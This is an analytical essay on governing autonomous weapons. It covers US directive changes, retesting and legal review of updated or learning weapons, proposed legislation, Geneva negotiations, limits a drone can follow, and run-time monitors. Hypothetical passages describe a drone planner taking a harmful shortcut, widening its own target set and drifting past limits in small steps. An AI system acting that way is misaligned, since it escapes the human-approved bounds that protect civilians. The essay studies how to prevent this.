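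A weapon's intended missions and environments can change without any change to its hardware, and commanders have a separate duty to use weapons consistently with their approval. So it would not help the commander much to argue that the rule is about modified versions and the sailors have only moved the gun.

### Retesting after an update

Many updates will not need another senior review but can still change how a weapon behaves. The directive therefore has a separate rule for testing changes made after a weapon's initial operational tests.

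An *operating state* describes a system's status. For an armed drone, the states might be flying to the search area, searching, attacking and returning. A *state transition matrix* sets out which states the system can move to from each of the others. A simple one for this drone could look like this:

| From | To flying out | To searching | To attacking | To returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying out | – | Yes | No | Yes |
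| Searching | No | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | No | Yes | – | Yes |
| Returning | No | No | No | – |

The bottom row describes an important safety feature. Once the drone turns for home, it can't attack anything, so a commander who recalls it doesn't have to worry about what it might hit on the way back.

Suppose engineers add a fifth state, in which the drone circles and waits for instructions. Testers need to find out how it behaves there, including whether it can still recognise a recall message. A different update might leave the four states alone but change the "No" in the attacking column of the bottom row to "Yes", so that the drone can use a leftover weapon on the way home. Each state may still work exactly as it did in the old tests, but a recalled drone can now attack, and an air controller who learned the old behaviour might route it over a town.

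A change to the matrix may therefore require new operational tests of the whole system. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees the Pentagon's testing of weapons in realistic conditions, decides whether those tests are needed and whether a new state needs its own tests. The 2012 directive required tests of new states and left only the decision on whole-system tests to the director.

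Scharre thinks the added flexibility over test methods is important because the technology changes quickly. That flexibility also makes the policy more dependent on one office. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. With so few staff, the director might find it hard to examine many updates.

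### What changed from 2012

The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, finished attacks in the intended time and were robust. The 2023 version requires these measures to "provide sufficient confidence" instead. This is a softer requirement, as Scharre says, but it may also be more realistic, since no set of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. The directive does not define how much confidence is sufficient. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the standard depends on what that official does.

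Other changes made the policy stricter. The old text limited attacks only in time, so a weapon could in principle attack the wrong district and still meet the requirement if it did so within the allowed time. The new text adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints. Scharre reads this as barring the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. A weapon could search a whole province for a week if its commander intended that, and planners have to turn the intention into limits that software can apply.

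The 2012 version also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not start choosing its own targets if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this rule. The practical effect may be small, because a weapon meant to choose its own targets when communications fail has an autonomous mode, and so needs senior review unless another exemption applies. But where the old rule set a clear design condition, reviewers can now weigh the risk and approve such a weapon.

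The exemptions also grew. Under the old policy, a supervised defensive weapon had to be at the installation or on the platform it protected, so people were nearby and could shut it down by hand. It can now be elsewhere on the network. If the network fails while the weapon is malfunctioning, someone may have to travel to it to shut it down.

The Pentagon also made waivers easier to request. In 2012 the policy and procurement under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs all had to join the request, and the legal review could not be waived. A request now needs only one official, and the waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review. That review is probably still required, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not cover, requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous weapon they intend to acquire or modify.

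### Legal review of weapons that keep changing

For most other countries, the duty to review weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not bound by the treaty, but its military services have carried out legal reviews of weapons since the 1970s.

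Lawyers doing an Article 36 review ask whether the law bans the weapon outright (as many states have banned anti-personnel mines), whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. They consider the weapon's normal and expected uses, but they can't approve every future attack. They might approve the munition on the coast road only for use where civilian traffic is light. If that condition stays in their file, the commander planning the noon launch will not know about it.

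Under Article 36, states don't have to publish their reviews, no outside body checks them, and only a minority of the treaty's members are known to have a regular procedure. The article also refers to a "new" weapon without defining when an old one becomes new. The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews would include a weapon modified after it has passed. That is easy to apply to a larger warhead but harder with software that changes every few weeks.

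In the roof-rack example, engineers might retrain the munition's recognition software on pictures of loaded vans and send out the new version. This doesn't change the munition's missions or targets, and it probably makes the munition safer. But retraining can fix one error and introduce another, so the new version might stop attacking vans and start attacking lorries that carry drainpipes. It needs testing before anyone relies on it. It probably doesn't need a new senior review, and lawyers may need only to confirm that their earlier reasoning still holds.

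A change to a weapon's data can matter more than a change to its code. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, identifies targets by matching radar signals to a library. Adding a newer model of an air defence radar already in the library would leave its targets much the same. But if the new entry were a navigation radar carried by both warships and fishing boats, lawyers would have to reassess from scratch whether the weapon can tell military objects from civilian ones, even though the change is only one more library entry.

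American policy requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy on new data, partly so that they can correct bad behaviour. But if the reprogramming produces substantially different algorithms, they need two more reviews by three officials. If the enemy starts disguising launchers as delivery vans, a munition waiting for approval may be useless, or may endanger people driving real delivery vans.

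American medical-device regulators, who face a similar problem, let manufacturers submit a plan for future software changes along with a product. If the regulators accept the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Reviewers could treat weapons the same way. For instance, they could approve in advance updates that improve the recognition of listed vehicles, provided each update passes a fixed set of tests and adds no new type of target. This seems the most workable approach for routine updates, but an enemy will try to force changes that the plan doesn't cover.

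Weapons that learn during a mission are harder to approve. Engineers train most military machine-learning systems beforehand and then freeze them, so the version in use is the one that testers examined. If a munition instead changed how it identified launchers during flight, the version that attacked would not have existed before the flight, and nobody could have tested or reviewed it.

Reviewers might accept some learning if the weapon could change only certain things. For example, a munition could learn how wind affects its steering without changing what it is allowed to hit. But if it learned which vehicles tend to travel with launchers and started attacking those too, it would have widened its own target set. Under the American rule, engineers would need senior approval to make that kind of change deliberately, so it would be strange if the weapon could make it without any.

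#### Britain and China

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, and its military lawyers review new weapons during procurement. Its 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the attack as it happens or control the weapon through limits they set beforehand. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on dependable AI, known as JSP 936, apply throughout a system's life, including after the ministry has bought it.

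Limits set in advance give people control only as long as the software interprets them the same way. Suppose a commander tells a weapon to attack "armoured vehicles" inside a certain area, and an update then makes the software count armoured cash vans as armoured vehicles. The commander's settings look the same, but they now permit attacks on those vans too.

China includes learning in its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. In a 2018 paper for other governments, it listed five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention throughout, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves. By "evolves" China meant that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected. In 2022 China called weapons with these features unacceptable and proposed banning them.

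The criterion addresses a real danger, but it would exclude very few weapons, because China appears to require all five features together and few armed forces would want a weapon with all of them. A munition that learned on its own to attack new kinds of vehicle would fall outside the definition if its operators could still switch it off.

Expecting a behaviour is also different from approving it. Engineers might expect a munition to start attacking fuel trucks after a few hours of learning, even though no official approved fuel trucks as targets. Or a search aircraft might surprise everyone by finding a route that its orders clearly allowed. A reviewer who asked only whether each system had behaved as expected would wrongly object to the aircraft and pass the munition.

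### The 2027 defence bill

The American rules come from a Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite them. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of the policy into law through its draft of the annual defence bill.

The committee's text would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association. It is also meant to clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has never clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system would need a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, and it would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record its target selection data and logic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a ban on applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate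 levels of human judgment".

The text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its effect would depend largely on how officials interpreted supervision. An operator can't watch a loitering munition that has lost its link, so such weapons could be restricted unless the Pentagon counted limits set before launch as a form of supervision.

The committee also wants a repository of incidents, covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help in cases like the roof racks, where nobody passed on what they knew. Recording deviations that harmed nobody would also be useful, since a drone that leaves its area over empty desert may do the same near a town. But units may not report them, because "unintended behaviour" is open to interpretation and a squadron that got its aircraft back undamaged may see nothing to report.

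The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) would require the testing director to publish standards for the AI components of autonomous weapons, in unclassified form as far as possible. Outsiders could then at least see what "sufficient confidence" means.

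Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, deals more directly with machines that change their own missions. It would require limits on each system's actions, targets, area, time and context, "which the system may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". A designated commander would have to review any attack on a previously unauthorised target and any material expansion of the target set or area. The munition that learned to attack a launcher's escorts would clearly break this rule.

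Schiff's bill would also restore the 2012 safeguard for lost link and extend it to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. These weapons could still attack without a link, but only targets, or types of target, that an authorised operator had already selected. The bill's definition of the designated commander, as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command over the weapon, is less practical. For the evacuation, that might be a four-star general an ocean away, who would be poorly placed to answer a question about one truck.

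The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the final defence act keeps them and takes effect. A motion to begin Senate debate on the bill won a 50–46 vote on 14 July 2026 but failed, since such motions normally need 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its own bill, while the Senate still had only the committee's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be a compromise between the two. It includes a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

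The 2023 directive appears to remain in force, past the President's September deadline for updating it. Any new version will have to account for a new organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and wants to give it some of the powers of a military service. The present directive separates the people who submit weapons for review, mainly the services, from the commanders who must stay within the approval. A headquarters that both acquired autonomous weapons and directed their use would have both duties, and its staff would judge whether a change their own commander wanted was substantial enough to need outside approval.

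## Writing limits that a machine can follow

Someone has to turn each mission order into settings that an autonomous weapon can apply. An officer can tell a pilot to "keep clear of the helicopters" because the pilot knows roughly where helicopters fly and will ask if unsure, but for software, someone has to choose a height in metres.

### From an order to a list of limits

Suppose the evacuation commander sends an armed drone to patrol 12 kilometres of the coast road, between a lighthouse and a cement works. The militia keeps missile launchers in sheds beside the lighthouse. The order is to patrol from noon until three, warn the ships before any launcher can fire, attack launchers where this would not endanger civilians, and keep clear of the helicopters. Each lap runs from the lighthouse to the cement works and back, and should take 20 minutes.

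The staff might translate the order like this:

| Part of the order | What the software measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Distance from the centre of the road | At most 1 km |
| Altitude | Height above the ground | 300 to 900 m |
| Start and end | Clock time | 12:00 to 15:00 |
| Target type | Similarity to a listed launcher, from 0 to 1 | At least 0.95 |
| Number of engagements | Attacks so far, including the proposed one | At most 2 |
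| Civilian risk | People detected within 150 m of the target | None |
| Delay | Extra time compared with the previous lap | At most 2 minutes |

The drone's ceiling of 900 metres keeps it below the helicopters, which fly above 1,000 metres. The 150-metre limit might be based on how far the warhead throws fragments. Staff should record these reasons beside the figures, so that if the helicopters have to come down to 800 metres at two o'clock, someone realises that the drone's ceiling is now dangerous.

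Testers have to measure how often objects with a given similarity score turn out not to be launchers, because a score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the object is one. The error rate depends on the place. On a road full of lorries carrying pipes, the software will raise more false alarms than in an empty desert.

Limits like these are much older than today's AI. Robert Work, the Pentagon's deputy secretary from 2014 to 2017, gives a short history of them in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). He writes that American designers restricted weapons that search for their own targets by giving them a library of approved targets, a search area and a maximum search time.

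The longer a weapon takes to reach a moving target, the larger the area it may have to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to where its target should have been and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship that can do 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting position after half an hour. After an hour, the radius has doubled and the area has quadrupled, so the missile has far more chances to find the wrong ship.

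A later American weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer.

### Testing an action against the limits

The table can be written as a single rule. Let *s* be the state of the drone and its surroundings, *a* the action it proposes and *t* the time. Each limit has a function *gᵢ*, which turns these into a number, and a bound *bᵢ*. The action is authorised if

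*gᵢ(s, a, t) ≤ bᵢ* for every limit *i*, and the order is in force at time *t*.

Minimums can be rearranged into the same form, so "at least 300 metres" becomes "300 minus the height is at most 0". The limits on targets, engagements and civilian risk apply only when the proposed action is an attack.

At twenty to two, the drone is 600 metres from the road and 500 metres up. It has attacked once. It sees an object with a similarity score of 0.97 and detects nobody within 150 metres. Every limit holds, so it may attack. Then a motorcyclist stops 100 metres from the launcher. This raises the count of people to one, above the limit of zero, so the attack is no longer authorised. A similarity score of 0.99 would not make up for this, because every limit has to hold separately.

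The order must also still be in force. If a drone has lost its link, its checks may show that every condition holds even after headquarters has withdrawn the drone's authority, as with the cancelled search flight.

The software can be wrong about the other limits too. The rule applies to the drone's actual position, but the software has only an estimate of it. If that estimate can be off by 50 metres, engineers should set the software's boundary at 950 metres to keep the drone within one kilometre. Run-time monitors, which check a system against its limits during a mission, need these margins too. A margin for people is harder to choose, because a camera that detects nobody near the launcher may have missed a family indoors.

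### Limits, preferences, reports and requests

Most planning software searches for the permitted action with the best score. Staff must therefore decide which parts of an order are *hard limits* that the planner must never break and which are *preferences* that it may trade off against other goals.

Suppose the commander would rather the drone did not fly over a clinic beside the road. An engineer enters this as a penalty of 50 points and sets a penalty of 40 points for each minute of delay. When a cloud blocks the usual track, the drone can go round over the sea, which takes an extra minute and a half and adds 60 points, or fly over the clinic, which adds 50. It flies over the clinic because that penalty is lower. That is fine if the commander only wanted to spare the patients some noise. But if the commander had promised the clinic's director that no armed aircraft would fly overhead, the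 engineer should have entered a hard limit.

If the order makes everything a hard limit, a storm that covers the whole patrol area may leave the drone with no action that satisfies every limit. The order therefore needs a fallback, such as leaving by a reserved route over the sea. If the commander does not choose one, the drone will follow the default its engineers set, possibly years earlier and for another kind of mission.

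Orders also need to distinguish a duty to report from a duty to wait. If the drone must report its first attack, it may attack whether or not anyone answers. If it must wait for approval before a second attack, approval is another condition in the rule, and the attack is unauthorised until approval arrives. Confusion between these duties caused the dispute about the casualty vehicle's detour.

If a drone must wait for a person's decision, its instructions must also cover what it does in the meantime. It could keep the launcher in view for ten minutes and, if no one replies, resume the patrol without attacking. Some work suggests building such pauses into a sequence of automated steps where they are feasible and useful, so that a person can review the system's status and stop it, let it continue or change the plan.

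### How small changes add up

The table's limit on delay contains a mistake. The staff wanted to stop the drone from falling far behind, but they only allowed each lap to take at most two minutes longer than the one before and set no limit on the total delay.

The militia needs 25 minutes to drive a launcher out of its shed, set it up and fire. In the worst case, a launcher comes out just after the drone has passed the lighthouse. The drone must then complete a lap, and it needs a minute to recognise the launcher and another to warn the ships. With a 20-minute lap, the warning arrives after 22 minutes, three minutes before the militia can fire.

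Now the wind rises, and the planner saves fuel by flying a little more slowly on each lap:

| Lap | Length | Increase | Within the limit? | Warning arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 min | – | Yes | 22 min |
| 2 | 22 min | 2 min | Yes | 24 min |
| 3 | 24 min | 2 min | Yes | 26 min |
| 4 | 26 min | 2 min | Yes | 28 min |
| 5 | 28 min | 2 min | Yes | 30 min |
| 6 | 30 min | 2 min | Yes | 32 min |

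From the third lap on, a launcher could have fired before the ships had any warning. By the sixth lap, the warning would have come seven minutes too late. Software that compared each lap with the previous one would not have detected a problem on any lap.

If each step may change a quantity by up to *d*, *n* steps can change it by up to *n × d*. Here, five increases of two minutes add ten minutes. The simplest remedy for this *cumulative drift* is to compare each lap with the approved plan instead of the previous lap. A limit of 23 minutes would keep the warning within 25 minutes.

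That remedy works only while everything else stays as planned. Suppose the staff allow up to 23 minutes for the lap, three for recognition and three for the message. Each limit is safe if the other two steps take their planned times. Then the drone takes 22 minutes for a lap because it has to avoid a cloud, two minutes to recognise the launcher because the drone is flying higher, and two to send the message over a poor link. The warning takes 26 minutes, even though the drone has kept to all three limits.

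The staff can prevent this by limiting the total time for the lap, recognition and message to 25 minutes. The planner can still take longer on one step if it saves time on another. But the staff can write this limit only if someone notices that the three times serve the same purpose, and the times may be set by different teams. For example, the aircraft's planners may choose the lap time while the communications staff choose the radio settings.

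Risk to civilians adds up in the same way. If a commander accepted a 5% chance of killing a civilian in each attack, and the risks were independent, the chance of killing at least one would be about 10% over two attacks and 40% over ten. An authorisation that limits the risk of each attack therefore also needs to limit the number of attacks.

### What resists being written down

The 25-minute limit captures part of the commander's intent, but only because someone knew how long the militia takes to fire. If the militia gets a newer launcher that takes 15 minutes, the drone can satisfy every limit while the ships are unprotected. A lieutenant on the road who saw the new launcher would probably understand that the patrol no longer worked. Staff can reduce the problem by listing the assumptions behind each limit and requiring the drone to report when an assumption fails, though it can report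 only what its sensors and software can recognise.

Entering a purpose as a goal for the planner causes a different problem. A drone scored only on keeping launchers off the road might score highly by wrecking a bus to block a junction. The limit on target types would stop it from attacking the bus. But the staff would have to foresee every harmful shortcut to rule them all out, and a planner that searches thousands of options may find one they missed.

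Proportionality is harder to write than intent. A rule such as "harm ≤ *k* × advantage" has no agreed unit for either side and no agreed value for *k*. The advantage also changes during the mission. Destroying a launcher matters a great deal at half past twelve, when three ships are loading, and much less at ten to three, when the last ship is almost out of range.

The staff avoided the calculation by forbidding attacks when anyone is within 150 metres. This rules out some lawful attacks, and the attacks it allows may still be unlawful. For example, the launcher may be next to a dam, or a fuel depot whose explosion would reach people 400 metres away.

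All the limits can also be met in situations nobody listed. The crew of a launcher might climb down and wave a white sheet, or soldiers loyal to the host government might capture a launcher and drive it towards the harbour to hand it over. In both cases the vehicle scores 0.97 and nobody else is nearby.

A list of prohibitions leaves everything else permitted, so engineers often prefer a list of permitted actions. The target libraries in Work's account follow this approach, since a weapon does not attack an object that is missing from its library. This handles unknown objects well, but not a known object in an unexpected situation, like the captured launcher. Engineers could also program the drone to request help whenever a scene differs from its training data, but the software may classify a launcher driven by friendly soldiers as ordinary.

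### Deciding before the mission

People can at least think about such cases before the mission, when they have time. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, develops this idea in a chapter on "advance control directives", which are meant to keep people morally and legally responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

The model is the advance care directive, a document in which people say what medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Devitt argues that commanders are in a similar position with some machines. A missile defence system acts too fast, and a swarm makes too many decisions at once, for anyone to think about each one. An underwater vehicle on a long surveillance voyage acts so slowly that its operators get bored and stop paying attention. In each case, a person nominally supervising the system may contribute very little.

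An *advance control directive* would record what responsible people have authorised a system to do in future circumstances. They would first do "advance control planning", working with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials until they knew how it behaved. Engineers would slow down simulations of a fast system so that officers could examine each decision, and speed up simulations of a slow one so that they could follow it.

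This could have caught the mistake in the patrol order. An officer who watched the three-hour patrol in ten minutes would probably have noticed the laps getting longer. An operator watching it live might not have, since a two-minute change is hard to notice over three hours.

Devitt treats the directive as a kind of contract that makes the limits of trust explicit, so that investigators can compare what happened in an incident with what people agreed beforehand. Devitt accepts that a contract may not fully explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. The chapter proposes a method, not specific legal requirements or limits.

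The medical comparison is imperfect because patients who write care directives accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander who signs a control directive accepts them largely on behalf of people on the coast road, who have no say. Good preparation therefore matters more, because nobody can defend the result by saying that the victims consented.

Work's seven principles also put the main decision before the weapon acts. In summary:

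1. A responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee the use of these weapons, and must lay out objectives, methods, rules of engagement and limitations.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for using force to machines, and people must make the legal determinations.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon must know enough about its performance, the target, the surroundings and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful.
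5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within authorised legal, ethical, operational, spatial and temporal bounds.
6. If the attack is part of a sequence tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, it meets the standard of appropriate human judgement. Supervision during the sequence is discretionary.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon may be behaving contrary to expectations, law or policy, and someone must investigate any unintended engagement against noncombatants.

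The fifth and sixth principles give the weapon a good deal of freedom, so the bounds are very important. Work does not say how large an area or how long a period may be before an attack is no longer "tied directly" to the decision that started it. An attack ten seconds after launch clearly meets that test, but it is harder to say so of an attack three hours later on a truck that was in another town when the commander gave the order. The fourth principle helps, because a commander who gave the order at noon would have to know enough about the road at three o'clock as well.

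The seventh principle could also help the commander notice drift. If the drone logs laps of 24 and then 26 minutes, that is evidence that the patrol is not going as expected, even though the software has reported no breach.

### Limits proposed by SIPRI and the Red Cross

An autonomous weapon's surroundings trigger its attack, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) propose three types of control to compensate for this uncertainty.

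Controls on the weapon's *parameters of use* restrict its targets, tasks, duration, area and effects, and make sure that people can deactivate it or that it fails safely. Most entries in the patrol table are controls of this kind. Controls on the *environment* change the place where the weapon is used. For instance, police could close the coast road to civilians from noon until three. Controls through *human–machine interaction* let people supervise the weapon and step in when necessary.

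These controls can partly replace one another. The CAPTOR mine, which the US Navy fielded in 1979, was moored in deep water and released a torpedo, without human supervision, when it detected a hostile submarine. Work considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects under the water, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. A weapon that attacked without supervision on the coast road would be far more dangerous.

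The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a ban everywhere on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk serious violations, including against soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike.

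This proposal suits what machines can measure. A camera can often recognise a launcher by its shape, but the shape of a bus does not show who is inside or what the bus was doing an hour ago. The restriction would not protect people standing near the launcher, so the patrol would still need its limit on civilian risk. It would also rule out some lawful targets, such as a warehouse where the militia stores missiles, unless a person selected them.

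### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed similar limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that may cause excessive suffering or indiscriminate harm. The CCW's group of experts, whose definition of autonomous weapons appears earlier, worked from a draft that its chair kept revising. Under the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons complied with international law.

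States were to ensure this through measures that included:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessment of the legal obligations
- limits on the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- a bar on the system significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission
- timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself
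- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

The measure on mission parameters comes closest to dealing with in-mission adjustments. It would clearly stop the drone from adding fuel trucks to its target list. But it covers only *significant* changes, and two extra minutes on a lap hardly seem significant. The system could therefore make a large change through many small ones, unless someone compares its current parameters with those a person approved.

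The United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair telling delegates in September 2026 that the draft now used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is a familiar legal term, but people still have to decide which changes are material to a particular mission. For the patrol, the staff could decide this in advance by stating that any change that delays the warning beyond 25 minutes is material.

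Delegates also argued about how much control the text implied. The wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel's delegate explained that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control, according to a United Nations transcript of that week's debate. Israel thinks people can exercise judgement through design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation. Canada likewise said control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack, depending on the context.

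The delegates disagreed about whether the measures were obligations. Canada saw them as neither existing nor cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. The ICRC said that all the measures were necessary, although the details would vary. It joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt, which asked to restore the number of engagements to the text. They have good reason to ask, because risk accumulates over repeated attacks, and limits on area and duration do not fix how many attacks a weapon may make.

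The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The UN disarmament office's meeting page lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's affirmation that the law requires human control and judgement, but said that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. It counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations. Russia told a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves.

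The report went to the treaty's review conference in November. The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further discussions to develop rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be legally binding. One diplomat who favoured new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". For now, the limits on a patrol like this one come from existing law, national policy and the commander's order.

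### What tight limits cost

Governments and officers who resist strict rules argue that such rules would remove much of the benefit of autonomy. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate objected in September to a proposal that people should remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout a system's operation. The delegate said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person would probably not have time to intervene meaningfully.

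Work makes a similar argument about a bomb that releases 40 small submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. If a person had to approve or abort each attack, the air force would need 40 operators for one bomb. Work warns that a blanket rule might push commanders towards unguided weapons, which could kill more civilians.

This argument is strong against constant supervision but much weaker against limits set beforehand. An operator can restrict an air defence gun in advance to fast objects coming from the sea, without having to intervene within seconds. The ICRC's delegate replied in the same United Nations debate that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. The delegate added that the draft measures set no maximum area or duration and reflect what armed forces already do. Work's own examples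 support this, since the older American weapons were free to choose a target, but only within narrow limits on where, when and what they could attack.

An enemy can still exploit limits set beforehand. The militia may learn that the drone never attacks when people are within 150 metres, and start parking its launchers beside the market. The commander could accept that the drone can't attack them there, use another weapon, or send the drone a new limit after looking at pictures of the market. Sending a new limit keeps a person responsible for the extra risk, but it needs a working link, which the militia has good reason to jam.

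## Checking limits during a mission and recalling a system out of contact

If the militia jams the link, nobody on the ground can stop the drone from crossing one of its limits, so something on board has to. Engineers can add a run-time monitor, a program much simpler than the flight-planning software, to check the planner's output and override it if necessary. They call this method *run-time assurance*. The planner itself is a poor choice for this job because it is often the hardest part of the aircraft to test, especially if engineers trained it on data instead of writing its rules by hand.

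### A simple monitor around a complex planner

A tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, published through the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a common design called Simplex. A drone built this way might repeat these steps several times a second:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as flying straight on for another second.
2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the drone, and where the drone would go if it then began a backup manoeuvre, such as a turn into a holding circle.
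3. The monitor compares the whole predicted path with the limits.
4. If the path stays within them, the drone carries out the planner's action. If not, a backup controller flies the manoeuvre until the danger has passed, and then the planner takes over again.

The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits and already be unable to stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but even braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would need about 125 metres to stop. A monitor that checked only whether the car had reached the wall would react too late.

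Under the Simplex design, the drone takes an action only if the monitor has already found a safe escape manoeuvre to follow it. If the planner's next proposal fails the check, the drone can fly that manoeuvre instead. The manoeuvre must end in something the drone can keep doing, such as circling, although fuel limits how long it can continue.

Engineers can check the monitor and the backup controller thoroughly without understanding the planner. They do not have to repeat that work each time they update the planner, which is a big advantage for software that changes every few weeks. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for hackers. They advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

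Civil aviation has a standard for this method, ASTM F3269, which covers ways to bound the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the thinking behind the standard's second revision in their paper *ASTM F3269*.

A backup manoeuvre is an in-mission adjustment, so the commander's order has to allow it. Suppose the search aircraft's monitor turns it away from the artillery fire and into airspace that brigade headquarters has reserved for helicopters. The monitor has prevented one unauthorised deviation by causing another. Staff should check the backup manoeuvres against the order as carefully as they check the planned route.

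### How far out an aircraft must turn

A *geofence* is a boundary stored in an aircraft's software. To enforce one, the monitor must account for how much room the aircraft needs to turn.

Suppose the search aircraft is flying at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, straight towards the edge of its area. In a level turn, its turning radius is

*R = v² / (g tan φ)*

where *v* is its speed through the air, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* is the angle of bank. At 30 degrees of bank, this gives 900 / (9.81 × 0.577), or about 159 metres. The aircraft moves forward by one radius before it is flying parallel to the boundary. If the monitor and the controls take two seconds to react, it covers another 60 metres first. It must therefore begin to respond at least 219 metres from the boundary.

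That figure assumes still air and a perfectly known position. The distance changes a good deal with the conditions:

| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Head-on approach at 30 m/s in still air | 219 m |
| The same, but approaching at 30 degrees to the boundary | 51 m |
| Head-on, with a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary | 331 m |
| Head-on at 60 m/s in still air | 756 m |

The wind adds so much distance because it carries the aircraft forward during the delay and throughout the turn. The aircraft also has to turn past parallel to the boundary before it stops drifting towards it. If the aircraft's position estimate could be wrong by 50 metres, the distance in the wind rises to 381 metres.

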